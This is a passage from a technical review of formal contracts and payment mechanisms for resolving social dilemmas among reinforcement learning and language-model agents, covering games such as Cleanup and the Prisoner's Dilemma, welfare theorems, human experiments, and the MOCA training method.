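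The condition on the starting equilibrium matters. In another of their examples, two players get 5 each in equilibrium, but each could switch to a different action and still get 5. One player can destroy this equilibrium with a tiny promise and then end the phase, which leaves the other player with no threat. The only remaining equilibrium gives the first player 9 and the other 2.

Geffner and colleagues also consider a simpler safeguard they call a rollback. Players make promises of any size and then vote on them, and a single objection cancels them all. This supports nearly the same divisions without the small steps. Geffner and colleagues consider rollbacks unrealistic in most settings because they let players cancel one another's binding contracts. But a designer can easily provide one in a simulation, and the acceptance stage of an augmented game already works this way.

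The last game shows how much the rules affect the division:

| Rule | Player 1 | Player 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payments | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 1 makes unlimited promises, and player 2 can't refuse | almost 9 | about -2 | 7 |
| Player 1 proposes a formal contract | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Player 2 proposes a formal contract | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Staged promises with a cap of 1, as planned | 4 | 3 | 7 |
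| Staged promises with a cap of 1, but both always vote to stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the voting rule and fines discussed earlier, a single proposer makes every equilibrium efficient, but the only possible division gives the proposer the whole gain. Staged promises can support many divisions. For example, with four payments instead of six, the players would get 6 and 1, and with nine they would get 1 and 6. But the last row of the table is also an equilibrium. If one player always votes to stop, the other can make only one round of promises, which isn't enough to move the players away from (A, A).

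Geffner and colleagues acknowledge such equilibria but consider them a limited concern, since rational players with aligned incentives tend to avoid inefficient outcomes. They also suggest agreeing on a default division, such as equal shares of the gain. Trial-and-error learners may need more help, because they have to find a plan that works only if both learners follow it for several rounds.

### Sharing the gain without losing it

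A designer can keep the stronger guarantee and still share the gain by choosing the proposer at random. The general model in the appendix to *Get It in Writing* allows such a draw at the start of an episode. After the draw, the game has a single proposer, so the proof of Theorem 3.1 applies whoever it is. Write $G = W^* - \sum_j V_j(s_0)$ for the gain from the contract and $p_i$ for the probability that agent $i$ proposes. Its expected reward is then

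$$V_i(s_0) + p_i \, G$$

If a fair coin decides who proposes in Cleanup, A and B each get 90 apples half the time and 10 half the time, for an average of 50. By changing the probabilities, a designer can divide the gain in any proportion without reducing total reward. Christoffersen and colleagues conclude that proposals by different agents are incompatible with optimal behaviour, but this doesn't hold when the proposer is drawn once, before play.

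The result is fair only on average, because one agent still takes the whole gain in any one episode. The draw also does not change rejection values, so an agent that does well without a contract keeps its advantage. Every agent also has to learn both to propose and to respond.

Rotating the proposer within an episode spreads the gain more evenly. Suppose A proposes for the first half of the Cleanup episode and B for the second. Each keeps 45 of the 50 apples in the half where it proposes and gets 5 in the other, so both end with 50. Stripping the orchard early would again lower the total from 100 to 90 and leave A with 10 fewer apples, so A still wouldn't propose it. As with the earlier orchard, this requires that agents can make the necessary payments in advance.

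Christoffersen and colleagues recommend limiting the size of transfers instead, and warn that this may reduce welfare. Such a limit works well in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the designer allows a fine of 1.5 but no signing payments, both agents cooperate and get -1 each, whichever agent proposes the contract.

In Cleanup, a limit can reduce the total without making the division fair. Suppose B proposes and the designer allows fines for leaving the agreed plan but caps the signing payment at 20. B's best version of each plan is:

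| Plan | Signing payment | A ends with | B ends with | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B cleans, A harvests | A pays B 20 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Take turns at the river | A pays B 20 | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| A cleans, B harvests | B pays A 10 | 10 | 80 | 90 |

Without the cap, B would clean and charge A 90, but the cap leads B to make A clean instead. The total falls from 100 to 90, and A still gets 10. If A proposes, the cap has no effect, because A needs to pay B only 10. A cap therefore works best when the agents are alike and the efficient plan already gives them similar rewards.

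### An outside principal

*Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2026) gives the right to propose to a separate party, the principal, instead of to the players. At each step, the principal offers every agent the same share $\alpha$ of the reward that agent produces and keeps the rest. An agent that accepts also bears a fixed cost for acting, and one that rejects gets nothing for that step. The agents differ in productivity, which the principal can't observe.

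When actions are fixed, the share affects only how the total is divided, as transfers under a formal contract do. But agents never pay the principal anything beyond the share it keeps, so their liability is limited and Theorem 3.1 doesn't apply.

Tłuczek and colleagues give the principal an incentive to be fair by subtracting a penalty from its objective, equal to a weight $\lambda$ times the variance of wealth among all parties, including the principal. In an extended abstract of the same work, they explain that if the principal's wealth were excluded, there would be no penalty when all the agents had nothing. The objective also includes the principal's income, because the penalty alone would be zero if everyone, including the principal, had nothing.

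The principal has to learn more slowly than the agents. If it adapted faster, it would cut their share to zero before they learned to reject such offers, and production would collapse.

The first test was a version of the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent collect coins on a grid. An agent receives 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for a coin of the other colour, before scaling by productivity. The results below are averages over five training runs. The equality index is 1 if all parties have the same wealth.

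| | Total wealth | Equality index | Wealth of the poorest party |
|---|---|---|---|
| No principal (agents only) | 44.6 | 0.952 | 18.0 |
| Principal that maximizes its own income | 3.4 | 0.200 | -0.2 |
| Fixed share of 2/3 for the agents | 45.5 | 0.947 | 11.2 |
| Principal with a variance penalty ($\lambda = 1$) | 45.5 | 0.992 | 14.7 |

The selfish principal ruined the system, including its own income. The fair principal did much better. It produced the same total as a fixed share with no learning, but divided it more equally.

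That division also gives the principal about a third of the wealth. The poorer agent had 18.0 without a principal, but each of the three parties had about 15 with the fair principal, so both agents were worse off. In this game, a principal that takes an equal share is hard to justify because it adds almost nothing to the total.

The second test, Gather-Trade-Build, is a more complex game in which two agents collect resources, trade them and build houses. With a small penalty ($\lambda = 0.1$), total wealth reached 306.4, compared with 180.7 under the fixed share and 171.0 without a principal. The poorest party's wealth was also highest with this penalty, at 75.5. Equality was 0.913, about the same as the 0.917 under the fixed share. However, results varied widely between the five runs late in training. With $\lambda = 1$, total wealth was only 152.3, so a designer would have to tune the penalty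 for each game.

A common share also leaves part of the dilemma unsolved. It affects how much an agent gains by working, but a constant share of an agent's own output gives that agent no reason to leave a coin for the other agent, who could gain more from it. A formal contract could charge the first agent for taking the coin.

### How people use transfers

Experiments with people suggest that how the gain is divided affects whether transfers work. In *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Charness, Fréchette and Qin (2005) tested three versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma with unequal payoffs. Students first made simultaneous, binding promises of how much they would pay the other player for cooperating. After seeing these promises, both players chose whether to cooperate. Each student played 25 rounds with changing partners, and a control group played the same games without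 transfers.

| | Cooperation without transfers | Cooperation with transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 15.8% | 53.9% |
| Game 2 | 17.5% | 68.1% |
| Game 3 | 10.8% | 42.9% |

An earlier experiment by Andreoni and Varian, which Charness and colleagues cite, raised cooperation from 26% to 50%. In both experiments, players could pay only for the other's cooperation. They couldn't promise payments that depended on their own actions, so they couldn't use the manoeuvre that spoils the public goods game. Restricting what agents can promise may therefore protect them from each other's manipulation, though the experiment didn't compare restricted with unrestricted promises.

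The students' cooperation depended on how much the promises offered each player, as well as on whether they made cooperation an equilibrium. When a promise left a player exactly indifferent between cooperating and defecting, mutual cooperation was about 32 percentage points less likely than with more generous promises, other things equal. Charness and colleagues compare such a promise to offering nothing in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other rejects the split. In the first game, among promises that could support cooperation in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, both players cooperated 77% of the time when the two promises were equal and 40% of the time when the promises widened the gap between the players' payoffs.

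The proposer in Theorem 3.1 makes the sort of offer that did badly in the experiment, one that leaves the responder no better off than if it refused. Reinforcement learners don't resent such an offer, but small prediction errors can make them refuse it too. The students were also a favourable sample, since the experimenters had sought out people with high grades or a background in mathematics or science.

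## Choosing what a contract can depend on

The contract space in Theorem 3.1 is far too large for any learner to search by trial and error. The experiments in *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* therefore use contracts with a single number, $\theta$. The designer decides which behaviour triggers a payment, so the proposer chooses only the size of the payment.

### Five contracts with one number

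| Game | Contract | Range of $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma with $N$ agents | An agent that defects pays $\theta$, which the others share equally | 0 to $N$ |
| Public Goods | An agent that invests $a_i$ pays $\theta(1-a_i)$, which the others share equally | 0 to 1.2 |
| Harvest | An agent that eats an apple with fewer than four other apples within a radius of five pays $\theta$, which the others share equally | 0 to 10 |
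| Cleanup | An agent receives $\theta$ for each piece of waste it removes, and the others share the cost equally | 0 to 0.2 |
| Emergency Merge | When the ambulance merges, it pays each car behind it $\theta$ per unit of distance between them | 0 to 100 |

Public Goods is a one-move game in which each agent decides how much of one unit to invest in a common project. In Emergency Merge, cars and an ambulance approach a point where their lanes join. Waiting is far worse for the ambulance than for a car, but a selfish car gains nothing by letting the ambulance through.

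All five contracts rely on the designer's knowledge of the dilemma. In Harvest, for example, the designer has to know that the damage comes from eating apples in sparse patches. Agents that do well with this contract have learned how large the fine should be and how to behave under it, but not which behavior to fine.

The contracts also apply the same rule to every agent of the same kind. In Cleanup, the payment goes to whoever cleans, so the proposer doesn't have to name a cleaner. At the highest payment rate, an agent earns as much from removing five pieces of waste as from one apple.

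Such simple rules can discourage actions that help the group. Near the end of an episode of Harvest, the group should eat every remaining apple, since nothing will grow back in time. But with any fine above 1, an agent loses by eating an apple in a sparse patch, so the last apples go to waste. A fine slightly below 1 could avoid this if, earlier in the episode, the agents expect enough later apples to make waiting worthwhile. A contract that also depended on the time could drop the fine at the end.

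### Public Goods

For two of the games, a short calculation shows which values of $\theta$ work. In Public Goods, every agent receives an equal share of 1.2 times the total investment, so agent $i$'s reward is

$$r_i(a) = \frac{1.2}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j - a_i, \qquad 0 \leq a_i \leq 1$$

If everyone invests the full unit, each agent earns 0.2. But an agent gets back only $1.2/N$ of each unit it invests, which is 0.6 with two agents and 0.15 with eight. So without a contract, nobody invests and everyone earns 0.

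Under the contract, an agent that invests one more unit also avoids a fine of $\theta$. What it receives from the others' fines doesn't depend on its own investment. Its reward therefore changes by

$$\frac{1.2}{N} - 1 + \theta$$

This is positive if $\theta > 1 - 1.2/N$, which makes investing everything the best choice whatever the others do. The threshold is 0.4 for two agents, 0.7 for four and 0.85 for eight. It approaches 1 as the group grows, so the range up to 1.2 contains suitable rates for any group size.

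Below the threshold, the contract has no effect on behaviour. With four agents, a rate of 0.6 leads to no investment, the same as having no contract, so a proposer that tries it gets no signal that a slightly higher rate would work.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma with three agents

The experiments extend the Prisoner's Dilemma to $N$ agents. If all cooperate, each gets $N$, and if all defect, each gets 1. Otherwise, each defector gets $N+1$ and each cooperator gets 0. With two agents, each payoff is 3 more than in the earlier table.

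With three agents, the largest fine in the range is 3. Each defector pays 3, and each of the other two agents receives 1.5 of it. The payoffs are then:

| | Each cooperator gets | Each defector gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three cooperate | 3 | – | 9 |
| Two cooperate | 1.5 | 1 | 4 |
| One cooperates | 3 | 2.5 | 8 |
| None cooperates | – | 1 | 3 |

Full cooperation is an equilibrium, because an agent that defects alone drops from 3 to 1. But one cooperator and two defectors also form an equilibrium, with a total payoff of 8 instead of the 9 from full cooperation. A defector that switches to cooperating gets 1.5 instead of 2.5, and the cooperator gets 1 instead of 3 if it switches to defecting.

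The fine is too small because the gain from defecting depends on what the others do. With three agents, an agent gains 1 by defecting when both of the others cooperate, but 4 when one cooperates and one defects, so a fine above 4 would make cooperation dominant. In general, for $N \geq 3$, the fine must exceed $N+1$, so no fine between 0 and $N$ is enough. The loss is small, since the total with a single cooperator is $(N-1)(N+1) = N^2 - 1$ instead of $N^2$. A designer could still avoid it by extending the range slightly.

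### What goes wrong without a signing payment

As described, none of the five contracts includes the signing transfer that the proof of Theorem 3.1 requires to align the proposer's interest with the group's. Without it, the proposer picks the contract that gives it the largest payoff, which may not be the one with the highest total payoff.

In Public Goods, the two coincide anyway, because the agents are alike and full investment gives each the same reward. They may differ in the three-agent Prisoner's Dilemma. With a fine of 1.1, one agent cooperating while two defect is again an equilibrium. The cooperator gets 1.1 and each defector gets 3.45. All three would accept this contract, since each would get only 1 without one. A proposer that expects to defect prefers this outcome to full cooperation, which gives it 3.

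The problem is more serious when the agents have different roles. Suppose A harvests and B can clean the river. Each square that B cleans brings A one more apple, and cleaning $x$ squares costs B $x^2/20$ apples that it could have picked in the meantime. If A pays $\theta$ per square, B cleans until the next square would cost it more than $\theta$, which gives $x = 10\theta$. The agents' gains over having no contract are:

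| Contract | Squares cleaned | A gains | B gains | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pays 0.5 per square | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| A pays 0.9 per square | 9 | 0.9 | 4.05 | 4.95 |
| A pays 1 per square | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| A pays 1 per square, and B pays A 5 on signing | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

A rate of 1 is best for the group because B then takes the full benefit of cleaning into account. But at that rate A hands over everything it gains, so without a signing payment it offers 0.5, and the river stays dirtier than is best for the group. Adding a signing payment aligns A's interest with the group's, because A can offer a rate of 1 and recover the money in advance.

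### Why richer contract spaces should help

A designer who can't offer every contract needs to know what a restricted set can achieve. Haupt and colleagues state in the journal version that, for general contract spaces, richer spaces lead to higher welfare, even under partial observability, where each agent sees only part of the state.

The argument behind Theorem 3.1 suggests why this should hold, provided that signing payments are unrestricted. Write $W(\theta)$ for the expected total reward when the agents play under contract $\theta$. The proposer holds each responder to its rejection value $V_i$, so it gets

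$$W(\theta) - \sum_{i \neq 1} V_i$$

The rejection values don't depend on the contract, so the proposer picks the contract with the highest $W(\theta)$ in the contract space. If the designer adds more contracts, the old ones are still there and the maximum can't fall:

$$\max_{\theta \in \Theta'} W(\theta) \geq \max_{\theta \in \Theta} W(\theta) \quad \text{if } \Theta \subseteq \Theta'$$

So "higher" here means at least as high, because an added contract raises welfare only if the agents play better under it than under any of the old ones.

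This argument holds even if the agents cannot see the full state during play, because they sign at the start, when each compares what it can expect with and without the contract. Limited vision may make them play worse under every contract, which lowers $W(\theta)$, but the proposer still prefers the contract with the highest value. The argument holds only if no agent has private information when it signs. Otherwise, the proposer may risk a refusal, as in the example of the hidden second orchard.

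The argument also assumes that adding a contract doesn't change how agents play under the existing ones. If a contract has several equilibria, agents might play a good one when the contract space is small and a bad one when it is large. In the three-agent Prisoner's Dilemma, a wider range removes this risk. If the proposer can also fine each defector 4.5 and charge for signing, it can secure almost 7, which is the total of 9 minus the responders' rejection values of 1 each. The equilibrium with a total of 8 would give the proposer at most 6, so it no longer accepts that outcome.

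Without signing payments, a larger set of allowed contracts can lower welfare. Suppose that A in the river example may pay B either 0.9 per square or nothing. A offers 0.9, and the total gain is 4.95. If the designer adds a rate of 0.5, A switches to it because its own gain rises from 0.9 to 2.5, but the total gain falls to 3.75. With signing payments, A would keep the higher rate and collect the whole 4.95. For the five contracts above, a designer therefore can't count on a wider choice of $\theta$ to improve the outcome.

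*Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* gives some evidence that letting payments vary with the state helps. In the Coin Game, the principal learned payments that led to the best possible total reward and cost, on average, just above 30% of it. A heuristic scheme in the same paper paid too much in some states and too little in others, and the low payments gave agents a reason to deviate.

### The cost of having more to explore

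Haupt and colleagues describe the choice of a contract space as a tradeoff between exploration and exploitation. A larger space may contain a better contract, but the agents have more contracts to try before they find it.

Public Goods illustrates how quickly good contracts can become harder to find as the contract space grows. A proposer that picks $\theta$ at random between 0 and 1.2 finds a rate that leads to full investment 67% of the time with two agents, 42% with four and 29% with eight. If the contract instead sets a separate rate for each agent, every rate must be above the threshold for everyone to invest fully. Picking the rates at random achieves this 44% of the time with two agents, 3% with four and about once in 19,000 attempts with eight. Separate rates add nothing here because the agents are alike and a single rate is enough.

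A real learner doesn't choose at random forever, and it can learn from partial success, for example when some of the agents invest. But these figures also leave out the difficulty of judging a contract during training. Each contract creates a different game, which the agents have to learn to play before anyone can tell whether the contract is good. Early in training, a good contract may look worthless because the agents haven't yet learned to respond to it. MOCA, the training method that Haupt and colleagues propose, is meant to deal with this.

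A designer can keep the contract space small by adding dependence only where it is likely to change behaviour. In Harvest, one more parameter could set how sparse a patch must be before the fine applies, so the agents could correct a poor guess by the designer. Letting the fine depend on the colour of the agent eating the apple would double the number of parameters and probably bring no benefit.

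### Searching for a contract from outside

The designer can also leave the search to a separate algorithm. *Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Concha, Park and colleagues, 2024) introduced this problem for a principal who sets the terms and then lets reinforcement learners play under them. An extended abstract with the same title (Molina Concha, Park and colleagues, 2026) presents a search method and tests it in Cleanup.

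The principal can judge a contract only by training a whole group of agents under it, which is slow and gives somewhat different results each time. The method therefore uses Bayesian optimization. It fits a statistical model to the results of the contracts tried so far, then uses the model to predict how an untried contract would perform and how uncertain that prediction is. It picks the contract whose trial should be most informative, trains the agents under it, updates the model and repeats.

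A contract must produce high total reward, and the agents must be willing to take part in it. Molina Concha and colleagues require that the agents already in the game do at least as well as without the contract and that newly recruited agents earn at least a set minimum. The search treats the recruits' willingness as a second objective alongside performance and looks for contracts that no alternative beats on both. It weights contracts by the estimated probability that the existing agents gain. These conditions serve the same purpose as the acceptance stage in the augmented game, but the agents never vote.

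In the experiment, five agents harvested apples, and the principal could recruit up to five more as cleaners. The principal chose how many to recruit and how much to tax the harvesters' rewards, with the tax going to the cleaners. Each of the five search runs tried 20 contracts, including ten to initialize the model. Under the best contract, the principal recruited all five cleaners and taxed the harvesters at only 4%. Each harvester earned 49.96, compared with 30.27 without recruits, and each cleaner earned 0.28, just above the minimum of zero.

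The harvesters clearly gained, but the group with the contract had twice as many agents, so the comparison doesn't isolate the contract's effect. Molina Concha and colleagues also report no comparison with a simpler search. With only six possible numbers of recruits and one tax rate, a coarse grid might have found a similar contract. Bayesian optimization should be more useful when there are several parameters and a grid becomes too large. As with the five contracts above, the designer had already decided that harvesters should pay cleaners.

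The cleaners gain very little for the same reason as the responder in Theorem 3.1. The principal maximizes total performance, so it has no reason to give the cleaners more than it takes to make them willing to work.

### When the contract can't tell situations apart

So far, the designer kept contracts simple to make them easier to learn. In other cases, the program that applies the contract has no access to the information that matters. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, prove that this can cause a welfare loss that no contract can remove, and argue that agents who care about one another can avoid it.

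Suppose the river is equally likely to be dirty or clean. Both agents can see which it is, but the program registers only whether B ran its cleaning beam. If the river is dirty, running the beam lowers B's reward by 2 and raises A's by 3. If it is clean, running the beam lowers B's reward by 1 and leaves A's unchanged. B should therefore run the beam only when the river is dirty.

A contract can pay B for running the beam, but the payment has to be the same whether the river is dirty or clean. B needs at least 2 to clean a dirty river, but any payment above 1 also leads B to run the beam on a clean one, so no payment gets B to clean only when necessary. The best contracts give an average total of 0, whereas cleaning only when necessary would give 0.5.

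Huang and colleagues state this more generally. A situation $\omega$ determines the payoffs from the agents' joint action $a$. The total payoff is $W(a, \omega)$, the highest possible total in that situation is $W^*(\omega)$, and $A^*(\omega)$ is the set of joint actions that achieve it. A mechanism $M$ is any set of rules, including contracts, fines and restrictions on what agents may do. Its terms can depend only on which group of situations, called a cell, contains $\omega$. In the example, the dirty and the clean river belong to the same cell.

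They call a cell incontractible if no joint action is best in all of its situations:

$$\bigcap_{\omega \in P} A^*(\omega) = \varnothing \quad \text{for the cell } P$$

The river example meets this condition, but the condition doesn't guarantee a loss. If running the beam lowers B's reward by 1 in either situation, a payment of exactly 1 leaves B indifferent, so cleaning the river only when it's dirty is an equilibrium.

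The theorem therefore needs a stronger assumption, strict incontractibility. It requires that under every available mechanism, there is a positive probability of a situation in which no efficient joint action is a Nash equilibrium:

$$A^*(\omega) \cap \mathrm{NE}(M, \omega) = \varnothing$$

The expected loss under a mechanism $M$, which Huang and colleagues call the cooperation gap, is

$$\Delta(M) = \mathbb{E}_\omega\left[ W^*(\omega) - \max_{a \in \mathrm{NE}(M,\omega)} W(a, \omega) \right]$$

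This definition makes the favorable assumption that selfish agents always reach the best available equilibrium. By the theorem, the gap is still positive for every mechanism.

The theorem holds because the total in equilibrium never exceeds the best possible total and is lower with positive probability, when no efficient action is an equilibrium. It is therefore lower on average. Since the theorem assumes finitely many situations and actions, the average gap under any mechanism is at least the probability of the least likely situation times the smallest loss from any inefficient action. In the river example, this bound is $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$, which equals the loss under the best contract.

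The theorem thus adds little to its assumption, which already rules out efficient equilibria in some situations. It is harder to determine where the assumption holds. Huang and colleagues consider complete contracts unrealistic and give examples of mechanisms that meet the assumption, but a designer still has to check whether the missing information in a particular application leads to a conflict like the one at the river.

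### How this fits with Theorem 3.1

The two theorems are compatible because they assume different kinds of contracts. Under Theorem 3.1, payments can depend on the full state and on every action, so each situation is its own cell. A forcing contract can then make the efficient policy an equilibrium in every situation, and strict incontractibility fails. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't apply when contracts can cover everything or when unlimited transfers can depend on the right outcome. In the river example, a payment of 2 that applies only when the river is dirty solves the problem.

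Their result is closer to Holmstrom's orchard, where payments could depend on the harvest but not on each agent's effort. It also limits what the richer-space result guarantees. With signing payments, the proposer picks the best contract in the space, but if none of them can depend on a crucial fact, even the best one may be inefficient. A simulation's designer can usually fix this by recording more. Outside a simulation, some facts, such as how carefully someone did a job, may be impossible to record.

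A contract in a Markov game can specify a payment for every state that may occur, and the program applies the right one when the state arrives. An unpredictable future alone therefore doesn't prevent a good contract, although Huang and colleagues argue that it makes some loss inevitable. The loss comes from facts that the program can't use even after the agents know them.

Their remedy is to change the agents. A prosocial agent maximizes

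$$u_i(a, \omega) + \lambda W(a, \omega)$$

where $u_i$ is its own payoff and $\lambda$ is the weight it gives to the total. In the river example, B gains $-2 + \lambda$ by cleaning a dirty river and $-1 - \lambda$ by running the beam on a clean one. With $\lambda > 2$, it cleans exactly when it should, and nobody has to pay it. In general, when $\lambda$ is large enough in a social dilemma, the efficient outcome becomes an equilibrium. This is a weaker guarantee than that of Theorem 3.1, which covers every equilibrium, and it comes from assuming away most of the conflict between the agents.

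### Hidden effort in experiments with language models

Huang and colleagues tested their argument with five language models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemma 4 31B. The first set of games had 30 scenarios each of the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt. In the Stag Hunt, cooperating is best if the other player also cooperates, but risky if the other player may not. In a harder version, each player also chose between high and low effort, and contracts could depend only on whether a player cooperated.

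The players either had no contract, agreed on one that nobody enforced, or agreed on one that a coding agent turned into a program and applied automatically. Some players were told to maximize their own payoff, some to maximize the group's, and some neither. The table shows how often they reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in the version with hidden effort, averaged over the five models.

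| | No contract | Unenforced contract | Enforced contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, selfish | 0.0% | 10.4% | 38.9% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, no instruction | 9.2% | 88.7% | 87.3% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, prosocial | 99.5% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Stag Hunt, selfish | 15.1% | 16.7% | 32.1% |
| Stag Hunt, no instruction | 28.1% | 94.4% | 82.4% |
| Stag Hunt, prosocial | 100.0% | 99.5% | 97.7% |

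With an enforced contract, selfish players reached the best outcome about 60 percentage points less often than prosocial ones in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 68 points less often in the Stag Hunt. As the theory predicts, the difference shrank when there was no hidden effort, to 16 points in both games, and was no longer statistically significant. The selfish players mostly did what the contract could enforce, cooperating 82% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 98% in the Stag Hunt, but they often withheld effort. Their earnings suffered less than these frequencies suggest, since they still earned 63% and 87% of what prosocial players earned without a contract.

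The players given no instruction are harder to explain. Without a contract, most looked selfish. When Huang and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ from such play in the simpler games, it was close to zero for every model except GPT-4o. Yet an unenforced agreement brought these players to the best outcome about nine times out of ten, including when effort was hidden. A purely selfish player would ignore such an agreement in a game played once. The models seem inclined to keep agreements, which neither theoretical type captures. The large gap in the experiment therefore depends on telling the models to be selfish.

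In the second test, agents fished from a shared pond for several months and could agree on rules such as catch limits. In one version, the fish grew back at a known rate, so the agents could in principle have written a perfect rule. In the other, the rate was random. Going from the least to the most prosocial of six settings raised the total catch by about 120 on average and kept the fish from dying out for about four more months. Unenforced contracts raised the catch by about 30 in both versions.

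Enforced contracts lowered the catch by about 28 when the rate was known and made no clear difference when it was random. Missing information can't explain the lower catch in the first case, because a perfect rule was available. The agents set catch limits well below what the pond could sustain, and they renegotiated demonstrably inefficient enforced contracts in only 12.2% of rounds. The contract space contained a good contract that the agents failed to find, so the known-rate result illustrates the difficulty of exploration better than it illustrates the theorem.

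Huang and colleagues warn that a single selfish agent can exploit prosocial agents and cause the shared resource to collapse. They suggest that agents could inspect one another's source code before cooperating, to verify that the others are prosocial.

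## Training agents to propose, accept and act under contracts

Once the designer has fixed the contract space, the agents still have to find a good contract in it and learn to behave well under it. The augmented game is also a Markov game, so the simplest approach is to run an ordinary learning algorithm on it and let the agents learn to propose, vote and play at the same time. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* calls this vanilla contracting.

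The algorithm in its experiments is proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method for training neural networks by trial and error. Each agent has a network that turns what it observes into probabilities for its actions, along with an estimate of the reward still to come. The agents play for a while with fixed policies. For each action taken, PPO then computes the advantage $\hat{A}$, which is how much better things turned out than the estimate predicted. It makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, but only by a limited amount. If $q$ is an action's new probability divided by its old one, PPO maximizes the average of

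$$\min\left(q\,\hat{A},\; \text{clip}(q,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\right)$$

where "clip" cuts off $q$ at $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. Pushing a probability beyond these limits brings no further improvement, so the policy changes in small steps. PPO then discards the data and collects new play with the updated policy. It therefore learns nothing about actions that the current policy has stopped taking, and a proposal is one of those actions.

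### How a good contract gets lost

In two-agent Cleanup, suppose A proposes a payment $\theta$ of up to 0.2 for each piece of waste that B removes. Both agents move almost at random at first. Under a contract with $\theta = 0.2$, B might remove 20 pieces by accident, which transfers 4 units of reward from A to B. A hasn't learned to harvest yet and might eat only one more apple than it would without the contract. That leaves A 3 worse off, so PPO shifts A's offers towards zero.

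With enough practice under the same contract, B might remove 200 pieces and A might eat 80 more apples, which would leave A 40 ahead. But B gets this practice only if A keeps making the offer.

PPO agents with continuous actions usually draw them from a normal distribution and learn its mean and standard deviation. Suppose B needs at least 0.15 per piece to make cleaning worthwhile. If A's offers start with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05, about one in six is high enough. If early losses bring the mean down to 0.05 and the standard deviation to 0.025, only about one in 32,000 is. A training run of 10 million steps contains 10,000 episodes of Cleanup, with one proposal each, so A will probably never make a high enough offer again.

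Responders can get stuck in the same way. A responder that lost reward under an early contract learns to refuse it. The agents play the original game after each refusal, so the responder never finds out that the contract has become worth signing.

### Phase one: practice under random contracts

Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning (MOCA) removes the proposer's influence over which contracts the agents practise under. For the first nine tenths of the episodes, the program draws a contract at random from the contract space before each episode, and the agents train under it without proposing or voting.

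The contract is part of each agent's input, so a single policy can learn to behave differently under different contracts. The idea comes from multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which one learner trains for many goals and receives the current goal as an input. Training this way takes much less computation than the Bayesian search by Molina Concha and colleagues, which trains a new group of agents for every contract it tries.

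Phase one also produces an estimate of $V_i(s_0, \theta)$, the value of each contract $\theta$ to each agent $i$. The draws don't depend on a contract's early results, so agents still get practice under contracts that did poorly at first.

The null contract determines the rejection values, so the designer has to make sure that training covers it. With uniform draws between 0 and 0.2, about 450 of 9,000 episodes have a payment below 0.01, and practically none has a payment of exactly zero. The networks then have to generalize from episodes with tiny payments to play without a contract. Reserving a tenth of the draws for the null contract would give the agents 900 episodes of training without a contract.

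MOCA follows the order of backward induction: the agents first learn to play under every contract, then to choose among contracts. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* has to alternate between these two problems because its principal offers a new contract at every step. It proves that this alternation reaches a subgame-perfect equilibrium in at most $T+1$ rounds for a game of $T$ steps, if each problem is solved exactly. MOCA's proposer makes only one offer per episode, so one pass would be enough if the first phase found equilibrium play under every contract. PPO doesn't guarantee this, since agents learning at the same time may reach a poor equilibrium or none at all.

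### Phase two: proposing and voting

In the last tenth of training, MOCA freezes the agents' play and trains only their proposals and votes. Each episode goes as follows:

1. The proposer draws a contract $\theta$ from its proposal policy.
2. The program multiplies the agents' probabilities of accepting $\theta$. The contract takes effect with the resulting probability, and otherwise the null contract applies.
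3. The agents play the episode with their frozen policies.
4. The learning algorithm uses their rewards to update the proposal and acceptance policies.

Play no longer changes during this phase, so the average value of each contract stays the same. A proposer that tries a good contract gets its full benefit immediately.

The product in the second step is the probability that everyone would accept if the agents voted independently, so the rule still amounts to a unanimous vote. MOCA then relaxes this rule to help exploration by multiplying only the acceptance probabilities of $\nu$ randomly chosen responders. The experiments use $\nu = 2$ in all games.

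Suppose each responder accepts half the time at the start of phase two. The probability that a contract takes effect is then:

| Agents | Responders | All responders decide | Two responders decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 12.5% | 25% |
| 8 | 7 | 0.8% | 25% |

With two agents, the only responder decides. If phase two lasted 1,000 episodes and these probabilities didn't change, eight agents would sign about 8 contracts under the unanimous rule and 250 with $\nu = 2$. Responders also learn faster from their votes with $\nu = 2$, because each vote decides the outcome more often. With seven responders, each vote decides the outcome 14% of the time, compared with 1.6% under unanimity.

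### What a partial vote changes

Theorem 3.1 assumes that a contract needs every responder's consent, so its guarantee doesn't apply to training with $\nu = 2$. With seven responders, the program picks any given responder only two times in seven, so a contract that one of them always refuses can still pass the other five times.

This can make harmful contracts attractive to the proposer. Suppose four agents can sign one of two contracts, with these gains over having no contract:

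| | Proposer | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract X | 9 | 1 | 1 | -20 | -9 |
| Contract Y | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

Under a unanimous vote, agent 4 refuses X, so the proposer offers Y. With $\nu = 2$, X passes whenever the program leaves out agent 4, which is a third of the time. The proposer then expects 3 from X and 2 from Y, so it offers X. The agents lose 3 in total on average, when they could have gained 8.

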